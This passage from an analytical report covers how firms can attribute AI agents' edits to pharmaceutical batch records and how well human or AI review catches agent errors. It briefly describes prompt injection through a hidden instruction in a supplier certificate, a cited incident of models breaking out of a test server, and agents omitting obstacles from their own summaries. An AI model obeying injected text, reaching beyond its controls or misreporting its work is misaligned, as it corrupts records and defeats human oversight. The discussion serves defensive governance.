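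South thinks existing OAuth works well for agents that stay within one organisation's systems while the user is present, but may fall short when agents cross between organisations, work unattended for days or serve several people at once. Brandt's request mostly fits the first case, though the handover between agents is the hard part. *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that would let every system in a chain of agents verify the chain back to the person who started it. Inside one firm, a single authorisation server can record each handover, as in entry 3. If lab-agent-02 belonged to a contract laboratory with its own server, the firm would have to trust that laboratory's record of part of the chain.

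There is another gap closer to the record. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to call tools in other software. The agent identifies itself to an MCP server, which then has to log in to the system that holds the data. South notes that this last login isn't fully standardised and often relies on custom work. If the firm's MCP server used one account for everybody, entry 6 would show only that account, however good the tokens were up to that point.

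The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far mostly asked questions about agent identity and authorisation. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outlined a possible project in which NIST's cybersecurity centre would build example systems from commercial products and publish a guide to them. The first phase would exclude external agents from untrusted sources. They asked how to ensure non-repudiation for an agent's actions and tie them back to a human authorisation, and how a firm can give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do.

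Galluzzo, one of the paper's co-authors, reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) that it drew more than 600 formal responses. Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) have since started a series of posts on the subject. In one post, NIST remarked that many of the problems with agents are ones identity management has had for decades. In September, NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines on protecting tokens, which matter here because a thief who copied token 5502 could edit the report as lab-agent-02, with Brandt's authority. But in November 2026 NCCoE was still asking for comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and listed no practice guide there, so a firm building such a system now has to choose among drafts.

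Other proposals focus on the log. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) identifies the lack of signed action logs as a gap and proposes a single record of an agent's steps and each human decision to approve, modify or deny them. *From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native* (Li, 2025) proposes that every agent sign its own log entries, include a hash of the policy it was working under, and post hashes to a shared ledger. Li describes this as a vision proposal and gives drug development as one use. Li's format makes references to the preceding and following agents optional, which seems a mistake because an inspector tracing DR-118 would need those references most.

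### What VITAL would have firms record

*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development and clinical trials, comes closest to the tablet firm's situation. The team, who work mainly at AstraZeneca, the trial services company IQVIA and the chip maker NVIDIA, reviewed 113 sources, compared existing rules and guidance (including Part 11) and interviewed 18 experts to design it. They found that the rules often mention audit trails and event logs, but few define how to reconstruct what an agent did between receiving a task and producing a result. Of the sources they reviewed, 92 mentioned documentation and only 5 mentioned limits on an agent's autonomy or points for human approval.

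They recommend that firms record at least the following for every run:

- the person or workflow that started it, the task and the system's standing instructions;
- the sources the agent retrieved and its intermediate plans;
- each call to a tool, with the settings used, the output, and any errors and retries;
- any safety limits that the agent triggered;
- the versions of the model and the agent;
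- the final output, what human reviewers did with it, and what happened downstream.

This covers much more than Part 11's audit trail. If lab-agent-02 had first tried and failed to open the file from the balance, the audit trail would not show the attempt, because no record changed, but under VITAL the firm would have a log of the error.

The framework also scores risk, to decide how much evidence a firm needs. The score is

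*R* = *A* × *M*(reversibility) × *M*(transparency) × *M*(patient impact),

where *A* runs from 1, for an agent that only looks things up, to 10, for one that changes its own behaviour over time. The multipliers start at 1 and rise to 1.5, or to 3 for patient impact. A score from 5 up to 10 is "moderate", and from 10 up to 20 is "high".

An agent that carries out approved actions within set limits, as lab-agent-02 does, has an *A* of 7. If its edit is easy to reverse, could affect patients only indirectly and leaves a log from which others can reconstruct what happened, the score is 7 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 8.75, or moderate. If the log makes errors hard to detect or explain, the transparency multiplier rises from 1 to 1.5 and the score to about 13, or high, so the same edit takes more work to validate. An agent that released batches by itself would probably be "critical" however good its log, because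 VITAL gives that rating to any agent with an *A* of 7 or more that takes safety-critical actions.

Burugupalli and colleagues call the numbers illustrative, and changing them can change a system's category. They applied VITAL to four uses, two of which were real AstraZeneca systems. One of these, which analyses how common diseases are and how doctors treat them, scored exactly 10 (high), but only 8.8 (moderate) with smaller multipliers. They haven't yet tested whether VITAL catches faulty agents, but plan to do so over 12 to 18 months with three to five systems. For now, VITAL's list of what to record is more useful than its score.

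### One vendor's audit trail

DnXT, which sells software for regulated documents, has described how its product records what agents do. It says no regulator has reviewed or endorsed the design. According to the company, the part of the software that saves data also writes the audit trail, so programmers can't forget to log an action. Each entry includes the user, the server's time, the action, and the old and new values. A source tag distinguishes people from agents, so an auditor could list every change that agents made in a given quarter. Agents can't create entries of the types "sign" or "approve". A daily check looks for gaps of more than an hour, but an agent could take many actions during a shorter gap.

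For an agent's action, the "user" is a service account that belongs to the customer's access key, which DnXT links to a named administrator, so the action is attributed to an owner rather than to whoever gave the instruction. If Brandt and Novak both used agents through the same key, entries in this format would show the same account for both. DnXT also admits that it doesn't yet record the model version, and that nothing links the entries when one agent triggers another. An inspector would need both the version and the link to trace entry 6 back to entry 2.

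DnXT also links its entries with hashes, but the fields it lists as inputs to each hash don't include the previous entry's hash. If the list is complete, someone who altered an entry would have to recompute only that entry's hash and update the copy stored in the next entry, not the whole chain after it. The list also omits the source tag. Unless DnXT stores the tag among the "details", someone could relabel an agent's change as a person's and the hashes would still match.

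### Where the chain breaks

None of this works if the agent never uses its own token. When it works in Novak's session, there is no "act" field, and the log records its actions under Novak's name. Agents that operate a browser by clicking and typing are the worst case because they bypass the checks on tokens, and South thinks their actions are nearly impossible to distinguish from the user's. The firm would have to keep such agents away from required records.

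A token's scope also limits an agent only on systems that check it. Burugupalli and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw in an internal server during a test of their hacking skills. The models reached the internet and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. Burugupalli and colleagues conclude that firms should judge an agent both by what it is allowed to do and by what it could plausibly reach if controls failed. For attribution, this means keeping other people's credentials and the log where the agent can't get at them.

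People can't approve everything an agent does. South gives the example of an advertising agent that makes hundreds of changes in seconds, and predicts that users facing that many requests would approve them without looking. The suggested remedy is a standing authorisation, in which a person sets a policy in advance and receives only unusual requests, for instance as a message on a phone. This is sensible, but it makes each entry less informative. If the head of quality lets an agent hold any batch that fails a test, the token shows only that she authorised such holds in general. The firm should at least record which version of her policy applied, so that a reader can see what she agreed to.

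Google's AP2 payment protocol tries to separate the user's general instruction from the decision to make a specific purchase by having the user sign a "mandate" for each. But for tasks authorised in advance, the agent may generate the purchase mandate itself if the purchase precisely meets the user's conditions, in which case the record contains two mandates but only one human decision.

OAuth is designed for programs that act for a single user. Suppose Brandt asks an agent in a chat channel to update the report, Novak tells it to use sample 11, and a production manager asks it to keep the section on the tablet press short. The report reflects all three people's requests, but the "sub" field can name only one of them. Saving the whole conversation would help, although it might not show whose request led to which sentence. South found no widely used protocol for agents that several people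 share.

**Instructions from documents.** An agent may also obey text that nobody at the firm wrote, a problem called prompt injection. A supplier's certificate could contain a hidden instruction for any AI that reads it to describe the ingredient as within specification. If the agent copies that description into DR-118, every token is valid and the log shows Brandt's authority for the edit. He authorised the agent to edit the report, but the supplier, or whoever tampered with the certificate, decided what it would write. Booth and colleagues list tracking the origin of prompts and data as one aim of the NIST project. An investigator with a copy of everything the agent read could find the hidden instruction, if someone thought to look.

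**Changed models and runs that don't repeat.** A supplier may update the model overnight, and without a version number in the log the firm can't tell which entries came from which model. VITAL calls for revalidation after any material change to the model, its instructions or its tools. Even the same version may take different steps when a request is rerun, partly because models generate text with some randomness and partly because the records it reads have changed. An investigator who reran Brandt's request a month later and got a different answer would learn little about the original run. Burugupalli and colleagues would test whether an agent stays within its limits and reaches stable conclusions over many runs, without expecting identical steps. To investigate a particular change, the firm needs a record of the run saved at the time.

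### Why the agent's own account isn't a log

Most agents finish a task with a readable summary of what they did. The model generates that summary in the same way as the rest of its output, and it may leave things out. An investigator will still be tempted to rely on it, because reading it is much easier than comparing six log files.

Burugupalli and colleagues give an example from clinical trial planning. An agent that ranks possible trial sites may lack some of the data it needs, continue without reporting the gap, and still produce a plausible ranking.

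At the tablet firm, the file of weights from the balance might be missing. After failing to open it, lab-agent-02 could rely on Novak's entry instead and report that it had checked which sample failed. That report could be true, but Brandt would learn about the missing file only from the gateway, which would have recorded the failed request because it handled the request itself. The firm should instruct its agents to report such obstacles, but it would still need the gateway's record to find out whether they had.

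The same caution applies to parts of the log. On VITAL's list, the tool calls, outputs, errors and version numbers can come from systems outside the agent, but the agent writes the intermediate plans itself. Booth and colleagues ask how agents could log their "actions and intent" in a tamper-proof way, but a tamper-proof log of intent preserves only what the agent wrote about itself. A plan that reads "verify the sample number against the label" is useful evidence if another system recorded the agent opening a photograph of the label. Without such a record, an investigator should treat the plan as an unchecked claim.

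### What the log proves about Brandt

If the six entries are intact, they are good evidence that someone using Brandt's credentials let deviation-agent-01 edit DR-118, that this agent passed a narrower permission to lab-agent-02, and that lab-agent-02 used it before it expired. FDA wants firms to attribute changes in laboratory data to a specific individual, and the log links this change to Brandt's credentials. But FDA hasn't said whether a person who authorised an agent counts as the individual who made the change.

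A log can be complete even when the work it records is wrong. *Benchmarking Local LLMs for Natural-Language-to-SQL Querying in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (Bhetwal, Bastakoti et al., 2026) presents a system in which a language model answers questions about synthetic manufacturing records by writing database queries. The model has its own read-only account, and the system logs each query's text, time and username, whether or not the answer is right. On 60 test questions, the best model's results overlapped with the correct ones by an average of only 0.34, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models tested were small enough to run on a laptop, and much stronger ones exist.

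In DR-118, the log shows that lab-agent-02 took the number 11 from Novak's test record. If the number on the sample label is actually 10, the report is wrong even though every log entry is accurate. Brandt gave his permission at 14:01, before either agent had opened a record, so the token can't show what he thought of the change. His signature on the finished report might show this, depending on what he looked at before he signed.

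## Whether human review of agent work is real review

On 2 April 2026 FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, that had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records. The firm had not reviewed these documents to make sure they were accurate and followed the manufacturing rules. It had also sold drugs without process validation, which shows that a process reliably makes what it should. The firm told investigators it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

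FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) cites only ordinary manufacturing rules for these failures:

| Failure | Rule |
|---|---|
| The quality unit did not review batch records before release | 211.22(a) |
| The firm did not review the documents its AI agents wrote | 211.22(c) |
| The quality unit did not make sure that procedures existed and that staff followed them | 211.22(d) |
| The firm lacked adequate process controls and had not validated its process | 211.100 |

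Purolea had stopped production by then. FDA told it that if it resumes production and uses AI for this kind of work, "an authorized human representative" of the quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. FDA also said the firm should hire a qualified consultant to audit its whole operation and should notify the agency before resuming production. It asked how the firm would verify that the drugs still on sale met their specifications.

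The letter is about review and doesn't mention Part 11 or electronic signatures. FDA's complaint would have been the same if someone at Purolea had signed every document in ink. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, quoted an attorney who didn't think the letter meant FDA was against AI. BioPharm International (2026), in *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability*, similarly interpreted it as allowing AI drafts that go through a firm's normal quality controls.

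Purolea is a poor guide to how AI affects a competent quality unit. Investigators found insects, filth and leaves in the building, and the firm had released products without testing them for microbes, so it would probably have received a warning letter even without AI. But its excuse about process validation points to a problem that better-run firms could also have. A reviewer could read every document the agent wrote, find no mistakes, and still not notice that a required document was missing. To notice that, the reviewer has to know what the rules require without relying on the agent.

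### What quality teams use AI for

Sharkov (2026), in *Quality Management Industry Report*, reported a survey of 100 quality teams in the life sciences. 10% used AI in quality work, another 17% were very likely to, and 80% of all respondents had at least one major concern. Montrium's *The State of AI in Clinical Quality* (2026) found that 47% of organisations did not use AI in clinical quality, 19% used it in one or two workflows, and about 2% used it across their operations. Nearly half had no clear owner for AI governance. Both surveys come from companies that sell to quality teams, and neither company's published account explains how it chose respondents.

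Manufacturers in general seem to be further ahead. Metrology News reported a survey of 2,263 managers and directors at mid-sized and large manufacturing firms, in which 47% used AI in quality processes, up from 33% in 2025. Automating documents was the most common use. Drug firms are probably slower because they have to justify a new tool to inspectors. Montrium's respondents named regulatory uncertainty as a barrier more often than any other.

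Drug firms that use AI often use it to draft documents. In *How Generative AI is Transforming Deviation Management*, Arora describes a method for writing deviation reports with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The investigator answers a fixed set of questions, such as what happened and where, and Copilot turns the answers into a formatted report. It can also draw on the firm's earlier reports. Arora says a contract testing laboratory shortened its investigations considerably this way, but gives no figures. He also insists that qualified staff review and approve everything the AI writes.

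Some firms also use generative AI for the replies they owe FDA after an inspection. Arora reports in *Re-imagining Inspection/Audit Response Writing with Generative AI (GenAI)* that, at a webinar for drug industry staff, 14% of respondents said their organisations used it for these replies at scale and 26% said theirs were running pilots. People who attend a webinar on this use of AI are presumably more interested in it than most.

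Nearly all of these uses depend on the same safeguard, a qualified person who reads and approves the draft. Faster drafting doesn't make the reading faster. Preum, a researcher quoted in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), warned that AI could "just shift the bottleneck" and leave doctors to fix its mistakes. A quality unit would have the same problem if it went from receiving five deviation reports a day to receiving twenty.

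### How many errors people catch

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system produces and to discount information that contradicts it. Psychologists first described it in aviation. Recent experiments have tested for it in people who check an AI's work, though none of the experiments described below used batch records.

A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, comes closest to a quality unit's work. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four. According to epocrates, doctors sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. Ninety percent of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy.

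In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write software with an AI coding agent. Each person did six tasks, and in two of them the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the requirements. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who found the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who didn't.

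Knowing the subject helped. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, though both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same holds in a drug factory, whoever reviews an agent's deviation report should understand tablet presses, and knowledge of AI matters less.

People did better when checking was simple. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (2025), Lester, Rowell and colleagues asked 30 pharmacists to compare a photograph of a filled vial with a reference picture and decide whether the drug was right. Without AI, they rejected 81.2% of the wrong drugs. With an AI that didn't show its confidence, they rejected 91.8% when its advice was correct and 76.7% when it wrongly approved the drug. With an AI that did show its confidence, these figures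 were 96.1% and 83.3%. But each pharmacist saw only two wrong approvals, so the 76.7% and 83.3% rates come from 30 decisions each. They differ by two decisions, which is too few to show that displaying confidence helps pharmacists catch the AI's mistakes.

The trial shows that AI advice can improve review overall. Pharmacists were right 91.3% of the time without it and 93% to 94% of the time with it, even though the advice was wrong in about a fifth of cases. A firm could honestly report that its reviewers had become more accurate since they began using AI, even if they caught no more of the AI's own mistakes, and possibly fewer.

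An older experiment found a much larger effect. As *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

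Some evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed studies of automation bias and found that many had paid online workers to judge things they had no knowledge of or interest in. When experts did tasks that matched their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0% of the general public and 3.9% of West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice after making their own identification. *For the record* found that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes that software had transcribed from doctors' dictation.

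The tasks differ too much to average these results, but they suggest that people catch more errors when checking is easy. A pharmacist has both pictures on the screen, while a doctor has to compare the draft with the patient's file. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of an AI's errors when correcting them took extra effort. *For the record* adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot. A deviation report is therefore difficult to check, since the evidence is spread over several systems and the worst fault may be something the agent left out.

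Better models won't necessarily solve this. They make fewer mistakes, but people also check less after a run of good work. Dissanayake and colleagues included tasks in which the agent's code visibly failed. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but a reviewer whose agent is usually right will see far more than one correct record between mistakes.

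### 400 approvals in a day

Suppose the tablet firm's agents produce 400 entries a day that need a person's approval, and one reviewer works through them in eight hours without a break. That leaves 72 seconds for each entry. If 2% of the entries are wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of those, an average of 3.2 of the eight wrong entries each day go into the record with a valid signature. That adds up to 800 over 250 working days.

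Is 60% realistic at that speed? Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from the theory of searching for ships and other lost objects. If it takes κ minutes on average to find an error that is there, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

1 − *e*^(−*V*/κ).

With *V* = 1.2 minutes (72 seconds), a 60% chance of finding an error requires κ to be about 1.3 minutes. That may be reasonable when the reviewer can compare a number with a picture of a label. If an error takes five minutes to find, which seems more likely when the reviewer has to open the press records, the chance falls to 21%.

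| Share of errors caught | Basis | Wrong entries signed each day, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | Pharmacists whom the AI wrongly advised to approve (Lester and colleagues) | 1.9 |
| 60% | The assumption above | 3.2 |
| 39% | Programmers checking a coding agent (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 4.8 |
| 33% | Doctors checking drafted replies (Biro and colleagues) | 5.3 |
| 21% | Lijo's formula, if an error takes five minutes to find | 6.3 |

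The programmers had far more than 72 seconds. Successful participants took 10.8 minutes, and at that rate 400 entries would take nine people a full day.

People tend to stop reading the prompts that ask them to approve an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is meaningful only if that person "can independently see into the loop", which a prompt written by the agent doesn't allow.

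Habit affects people differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users let agents proceed automatically more often than beginners did, but also interrupted them more often. These users may have learned where to look. However, people have to watch an agent work to interrupt it, and a reviewer who gets a queue of finished entries in the morning is too late to do so.

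Each signature under Part 11 carries a time, which gives an inspector one way to notice hurried review. If approvals are about 72 seconds apart, the reviewer can have spent no longer than that on each. A longer gap proves less, because the reviewer may have spent some of it on something else.

### Checking a sample

A firm could have its reviewer check fewer entries more thoroughly. A random 5% of the 400 is 20 entries, which allows 24 minutes for each, enough to open the underlying files. Hospitals have done something similar with AI-written notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 doctors used an AI tool for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them (4.7%), scoring each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it might do if uncorrected.

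Sampling measures how often the agent is wrong, but it removes few errors. If eight of a day's 400 entries are wrong, a sample of 20 will contain none of them on about two days out of three. Sampling therefore can't replace review where the law reserves the approval to a person, as with a batch release. It suits entries that nobody has to approve, such as readings an agent copies from one system to another.

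Lijo works out when a person could sensibly stop checking every item. If checking an item takes κ minutes, and an error takes *R* minutes to repair when found at once or *c* minutes when found later, checking saves time only while the error rate is above κ/(*c* − *R*). With κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, that rate is 5/590, or 0.85%. To be 95% confident that an agent is below this rate, the firm needs to check 352 items in a row without finding an error, because an agent with a 0.85% error rate would pass 352 checks only one time in twenty.

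Ten hours is a low estimate of the harm from a wrong entry in a batch record, which could lead to a recall. At 100 hours, the threshold drops to about 0.08% and the firm needs about 3,600 checks with no errors found. It would have to start again if the supplier changed the model. The calculation also assumes that the checker finds every error in the sample. If they find only 60%, a clean record is much weaker evidence that the error rate is below the threshold.

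### Spending the time where the risk is

Reviewers could also spend most of their time on the entries most likely to do harm. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth routine approval, the reviewer is tired and keeps clicking "approve", so the system that requires more human review can be less safe.

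Lijo's formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit, again assuming that an error takes five minutes to find. A reviewer who spends 72 seconds on every entry catches 21% of the eight errors, or 1.7. If the reviewer instead spends ten minutes on each of the 40 riskiest entries, the chance of catching an error in one of those entries rises to 86%. If those 40 entries contain six of the eight errors, the reviewer catches 5.2. If they contain only two, the reviewer still catches 1.7, with 80 minutes of the day left over.

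The weakness is in choosing which cases people review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of payments under America's food assistance programme. When people reviewed only the cases that an AI had flagged, between 17 and 21 jurisdictions reached the study's target, depending on how well the AI detected errors. When people also carried out ordinary reviews, between 25 and 27 did. The AI couldn't detect some kinds of error, however well it detected the others.

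This matches what happened to Bhandari's client, whose tool rated one site's deviations too low for months while people approved every rating. The 80 spare minutes would therefore be well spent checking a few entries chosen at random from the 360 that the system rated safe. The firm should also set the risk categories itself, because an agent that changes a sample number and then labels the change "low risk" in effect exempts it from review.

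### Testing the reviewer

An ordinary approval log doesn't show how many errors a reviewer misses. A firm could find out by putting entries with known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. It would then tell the reviewer the results. Dissanayake and colleagues did this in their experiment. After three tasks, they showed participants how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though practice may account for part of the rise. Participants' confidence barely changed, which is another reason for a firm to measure how well its reviewers catch errors instead of asking them.

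A few planted errors aren't enough to judge an individual reviewer. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, their true detection rate could be from about 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The firm would also have to keep planted errors out of the real records, because an inaccurate batch record breaks the rules whatever the reason. It could use altered copies of closed files and have the system discard them after the reviewer decides. If attention fades as quickly after a caught error as it did in that experiment, the firm would have to plant errors often.

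Reviewers could also be required to write down why they approved something. A reason such as "Label photograph shows 11, and the press log has sample 11 at 10:30" shows later readers what the reviewer looked at and lets anyone check it, while "Reviewed and approved" gives them no useful information. Managers and inspectors may benefit more from these reasons than the reviewers do. In Pharmaceutical Online (2026), an industry speaker named Modi advised reviewers to follow written procedures and be able to show an inspector that trained staff had used the tool properly.

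There is less evidence that written reasons help people catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a related measure, a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations from the AI do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong advice more. If the agent also writes the reason for the approval, that only adds another text that nobody has read.

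Links to the original evidence look more promising. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court files used an AI assistant that cited the relevant documents. Their accuracy improved by 6.0% and they took over 25% less time on each requirement. For the tablet firm, this would mean showing the reviewer the photograph of the label beside the agent's proposed number, so that the task is more like the pharmacists' than the doctors'.

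Having reviewers form their own view before they see the agent's answer might also help. The cadets and members of the public who seldom followed wrong advice had committed to an answer before receiving it. Brandt could look at the label and enter the sample number before the system shows him the one lab-agent-02 found. That would be too slow for 400 entries but manageable for the 40 riskiest.

### A second AI as the checker

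The firm could also have one AI agent check another. An AI checker can compare all 400 entries with their source files overnight without getting tired. It applies the same instructions to every entry, whereas a human reviewer may be stricter on Monday morning than on Friday afternoon. For tedious comparisons like this, it will often do better than a person who has 72 seconds per entry.

Lijo tested an AI reviewer on short briefs drafted by another AI, each containing nine figures from company filings. When he told the reviewer how often the drafter really made mistakes, it let no wrong figures through. When he told it that the drafter was ten times more reliable than it was, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs. He used only one model, but the result shows that a single sentence in an AI checker's instructions can make it consistently careless.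 The tablet firm should keep those instructions under the same change control as the quality unit's other procedures.

Advice from other systems can sway an AI checker too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) gave AI agents false findings about images after the agents had stated a position. How much they deferred to a finding depended on its stated source, although this was a pilot and its comparison didn't fully isolate the effect of the source. A checker that reads the first agent's confident summary before the evidence might be swayed in the same way.

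The most serious objection is that the two agents may make the same mistakes. Suppose the checker catches 90% of the errors it can detect. If it can detect all eight, fewer than one a day gets through. If half of them are errors that both agents make, those four get through, plus 10% of the other four, for a total of 4.4, which is more than the human reviewer who catches 60% would miss. Two agents built on the same model are likely to misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. Using a different supplier's model may help, but not if both agents read the same wrong record. If the value is 10 on the label but 11 in Novak's test record, agents that consult only the test record will agree on 11.

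The firm can measure how often both agents miss the same errors by giving them the same planted errors and counting those that neither finds. It can also have the checker work from different evidence, such as the photograph of the label when the first agent used the database.

An AI checker can't take the quality unit's place under section 211.22, however well it performs. If only the checker has looked at the deviation report, the firm has no accountable reviewer to present to an inspector. The checker may hold a batch or send an entry back, but a person still has to review its clean results. It is tempting to accept those results without looking because two systems now agree.

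Firms could reduce that temptation by having the checker look for objections instead of giving a verdict. *It's Not the AI,... It's the Way You Use It* (2025), which is based on interviews with experts, proposes using language models as devil's advocates in deviation investigations. It describes these investigations as rushed and too ready to blame "human error". Before Brandt signs DR-118, a second agent might point out that nobody has compared the sample number with the label, or that three earlier reports on the same tablet press reached the same conclusion. Brandt would then have to check the label or write down why he didn't.

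## Who answers when an agent's record is wrong

Suppose Novak's sample is labeled 10, but lab-agent-02 records it as 11. The firm therefore discards the tablets it pressed from 10:30 onwards and sells the rest, including 15 minutes' worth that are too light. Patients complain, and FDA asks who is responsible.

A name in a record is useful because people can ask the person named what happened, retrain them, and punish them if they did wrong, which also warns others. Most of this doesn't work with an agent. The firm can change its instructions or take away its access, but its explanation may be made up and nobody can fine or imprison it, so someone else has to answer when its record is wrong.

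### The employee and the firm's policy

Under section 11.10(j) in the eCFR, a firm must have and follow written policies that make people "accountable and responsible" for whatever they do under their electronic signatures.

The 1994 proposal said "liable", but commenters asked for "responsible". FDA agreed because "responsible" sounded more positive and would support a wider range of disciplinary measures. The section is therefore about how employers discipline their staff, from retraining to dismissal. One commenter objected that nobody can regulate honesty. FDA accepted this but still wanted employees to understand the consequences of falsifying a record.

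Some commenters asked FDA for an exception for misused signatures, so that people would be held accountable only for intentional falsification. FDA refused, though it recognized limits on disciplining people who weren't at fault. It also expected firms to investigate any weakness in their security that had allowed the misuse.

Another commenter wanted section 11.10(j) to cover companies as well. FDA saw no need, because individuals apply signatures and companies don't. This leaves a gap when lab-agent-02 edits a record through its own account, since nobody has signed the edit. Analysts also made unsigned edits, but the audit trail named a person the firm could discipline. A firm can close the gap with a policy that makes the account's owner, or whoever gave the agent its task, answerable for the edit, though section 11.10(j) doesn't require this.

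### The firm and its senior officers

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, shipping an adulterated drug across state lines is a strict-liability misdemeanour, meaning prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone knew about the problem. The tablet firm would be guilty whether the wrong number came from Novak, an agent or a faulty balance. KVK Research, a generic drug maker in Pennsylvania, pleaded guilty to misdemeanour charges of shipping adulterated drugs, according to the Justice Department's *Generic Pharmaceuticals Manufacturer Pleads Guilty, Agrees to $1.5 Million Criminal Penalty*.

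A court can convict individuals of the same misdemeanour. The leading case concerned Dotterweich, president of a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Two shipments were misbranded (wrongly labelled) and one was adulterated. The jury couldn't agree on a verdict for the company but convicted Dotterweich. An appeal court reversed the conviction because it thought the law normally applied only to the company.

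In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), Justice Frankfurter wrote the Supreme Court opinion that restored Dotterweich's conviction. He reasoned that a company can act only through people, and that if those people were immune, penalties on the company might become little more than a "license fee" for illegal business. He accepted that the law could be hard on people who hadn't knowingly done wrong, but said Congress had preferred to put the risk on those who at least had the opportunity to inform themselves rather than on a public that had no way to protect itself. The offence covers everyone with "a responsible share" in the shipment. Frankfurter declined to define which employees that meant, and left it to prosecutors, judges and juries.

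The Court explained the limits in 1975. Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with 874 shops and about 36,000 employees. FDA had written to him in 1970 about unsanitary conditions in the firm's Philadelphia warehouse. It found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse in 1971, and signs of them again the following March. Park testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could have done nothing more constructive. A jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts.

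Chief Justice Burger (1975), in *United States v. Park*, upheld Park's conviction. The government had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so. Being president wasn't enough to make him guilty, but delegating the work didn't remove his authority. Burger also held that prosecutors could use the Philadelphia warning to answer Park's claim that he had justifiably relied on his staff. Officers may still argue that they were powerless to prevent a violation, because the Act doesn't require the "objectively impossible". They have to produce some evidence of this, but the government must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

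Three justices dissented in Park's case. The Supreme Court later declined to revisit the rule, according to Liskow's *U.S. Supreme Court's Decision Not to Take Certiorari*.

### Prosecutions for false records

To convict someone of falsifying a record, prosecutors usually have to prove what that person knew or intended. A first felony conviction under the Act requires "intent to defraud or mislead", which includes intent to mislead FDA, according to the legal blog Subject to Inquiry (2025). The general law on false statements to the government covers those made knowingly and wilfully, according to HHS (2026), FDA's parent department. Prosecutors often bring wire fraud charges against people who invent trial data, as in the Justice Department's *Doctor and Staff Charged with Falsifying Data in Clinical Drug Trials*. Wire fraud also requires intent, and each count carries up to 20 years in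 prison.

Staff at Able Laboratories retested failing drugs until they passed. Shashikant Shah, the vice president for quality, pleaded guilty to conspiracy and received 18 months in prison (RAPS). FDA also debarred him and three colleagues in 2012. One of the three was a laboratory manager whom FDA accused of supervising false entries in chemists' notebooks (Outsourcing-Pharma). Another had falsified tests of a painkiller in September 2003 (FDA, 2012).

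A debarred person can't work in any capacity for a company with an approved or pending drug application. A company that employs one risks fines and the rejection of its applications. FDA can also debar firms, but its public list for drug applications names only people.

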